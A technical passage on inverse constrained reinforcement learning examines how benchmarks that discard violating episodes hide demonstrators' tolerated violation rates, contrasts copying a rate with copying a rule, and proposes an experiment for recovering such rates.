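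*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* infers preferences and shared constraints from unlabelled trajectories of people who want different things. The algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each type of demonstrator, updates its estimate of each type's preferences, and repeats. It then forbids states whose removal makes the whole dataset more likely. From 20 shuffled trajectories by the two demonstrators, one preferring grass and the other rock, it recovered both sets of preferences and the shared ban on water.

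The ban applies to everyone, and the algorithm considers banning only states that nobody visited. If one tolerant demonstrator had crossed the water once, the algorithm could not have inferred the ban for anybody. Grouping trajectories by tolerance instead of preference wouldn't solve the problem, because a single trajectory either contains a violation or doesn't. The algorithm could fit the data perfectly with one type that always breaks the limit and another that never does, however often each real person breaks it.

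### Benchmarks that discard the violations

The most widely used test data for ICRL contain no violations. To build the benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained simulated experts with the true constraint, ran them in the test environments, and recorded only episodes without violations until they had enough. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues followed the same procedure.

Liu and colleagues made the benchmark's limits binding by choosing ones that an unconstrained agent tends to break for the sake of reward. This suits the study of tolerated rates, but the filter then removes the violation rate that the demonstrations would otherwise show. An expert who breaks the limit in 2% of episodes and one who breaks it in 60% both end up with a recorded rate of zero.

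The filter also makes risky behaviour look safe. Suppose a machine jams in 8% of jobs at medium speed, and the dataset omits jobs with a jam. A learner that estimates the chance of a jam from the remaining jobs will conclude that medium speed carries no risk. It then can't tell from the demonstrator's choice of medium speed how much risk she accepts.

Researchers could recover some of the information without new experiments by reporting how many episodes they discarded. If they needed 125 runs to collect 100 clean ones, the expert violated the constraint in about 20% of runs. That rate would still combine violations the expert tolerates with violations caused by error, because the algorithm that trains the experts is imperfect. The benchmark would need experts trained to a stated violation rate, and every episode they produce. Gaurav's experiments come closest, since his demonstrators obey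 a chance constraint, but he gives the learner the same rate that he gave them.

### Copying the rate or setting it

Even if a learner knows how often the demonstrator violates the constraint, an agent that copies this rate in a new place may be obeying a different rule from hers. Suppose a forklift driver can use a fast aisle or a slow one on each shift. In the recordings, she uses the fast aisle on 30% of shifts, and it causes a collision on 10% of those shifts, so 3% of all shifts have a collision. She may be limiting collisions to 3% of shifts, or following an employer's rule that allows the fast aisle on 30% of shifts. The table shows what each rule implies in other warehouses.

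| Chance of a collision per shift in the fast aisle | Use of fast aisle, limit of 3% on collisions | Shifts with a collision | Use of fast aisle, limit of 30% on its use | Shifts with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 30% | 3% | 30% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 3% | 30% | 6% |

The rules lead to the same behavior only in the warehouse where the driver made the recordings. Where hazards are twice as common, following the budget on use doubles the collision rate, and an agent that kept to 3% would use the fast aisle half as much as one that kept to the budget. In the safest warehouse the 3% limit no longer binds, so a driver with that limit has collisions on only 2% of shifts, although her tolerance hasn't changed.

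Even a perfect estimate of the courier's tolerance might be the wrong setting for the agent. She may accept collisions because she can recover from them, while a robot can't. The people she endangers may not share her tolerance either. And a firm that deploys a thousand agents at a 3% rate will have about 30 collisions per shift, which a person deciding for herself never had to consider. But a rate of zero would lower the reward, since an agent that never took the toll road would get 6 instead of the courier's average of 7.2.

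A user who wants a stricter rate can't just enter it when the learner infers the cost, because the inferred limit may then disappear. It is safer to infer the cost with the demonstrator's rate and then train the agent under that cost with the rate the user prefers. With 30% for inference and 10% for training, the courier's agent takes the toll road on 10% of trips and earns 6.4 on average.

Setting a rate doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. The SafeQIL agents learned from people whose cost was zero on every task, but the agents' own average costs were between 29 and 70. Gaps that large would hide any difference between copying a 1% rate and copying a 3% rate.

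### An experiment on recovering the rate

Testing whether a learner can recover a tolerated violation rate requires demonstrators whose true rate is known to the researchers but not to the learner. The experiments by McPherson and colleagues and by Gaurav don't test this, because the learner received the correct rate.

The tasks should differ in how much the demonstrator gains from a violation, because a single level of temptation can't distinguish a cap from a penalty, as an example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour shows. They prove that, for a demonstrator who values randomness, a limit on a cost is equivalent to a suitable penalty on that cost. When the tempting action is worth 2 more, capping it at 75% of choices produces the same behaviour as a penalty of 0.90. The table shows how often the tempting action is chosen when its advantage changes but the cap and the penalty stay the same.

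| Advantage of the tempting action | No limit | Cap of 75% | Penalty of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 62% | 40% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 52% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 89% |

As with the courier's tolls, the share of violations stops rising at the limit under a cap, but keeps changing with the reward under a penalty. Researchers could therefore estimate the tolerated rate from the level at which the curve of share against reward flattens. If the curve never flattened, it would show that the demonstrator has no fixed rate to recover.

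A practical design might use simulated demonstrators with tolerated violation rates of 0%, 1%, 5% and 20%, on tasks with at least four levels of temptation, including one where breaking the limit brings no benefit. The researchers would check each demonstrator's actual rate under the true cost, keep every episode and record who produced it. Estimating a 5% rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 episodes. The dataset should also include demonstrators with no tolerated rate, such as one who is penalized for violations, one who is risk-averse and one who obeys a hard limit but slips. A learner fails if it confidently assigns a 5% tolerated rate to the one who slips, even if it does well on the others.

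The main result should be the error in the inferred rate. The trained agent's violation rate and reward are not substitutes for it. Where the limit doesn't bind, the demonstrations give only a lower bound on the tolerated rate, so the learner should report a range, and the researchers should count how often that range contains the true rate. A sensible baseline is the highest violation rate that the demonstrator shows on any task. If an elaborate method can't beat it, the learned constraint adds nothing to the estimate. The researchers should then move the agent to a task with more hazards and compare its behaviour with the same demonstrator's, which would expose a learner that has found the right rate but the wrong rule.

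The same design could work with people if the researchers assigned the rate. They could pay a bonus for speed in a driving simulator and withhold it from anyone who crashes more than five times in 100 runs. But a participant with a 5% chance of crashing on each run would lose the bonus 38% of the time. To reduce her risk of losing it to 5%, she would have to aim for a crash rate of about 2.6%. The assigned rate would therefore be an upper limit on the rate she was aiming for, and researchers would know the exact rate only for the simulated demonstrators.
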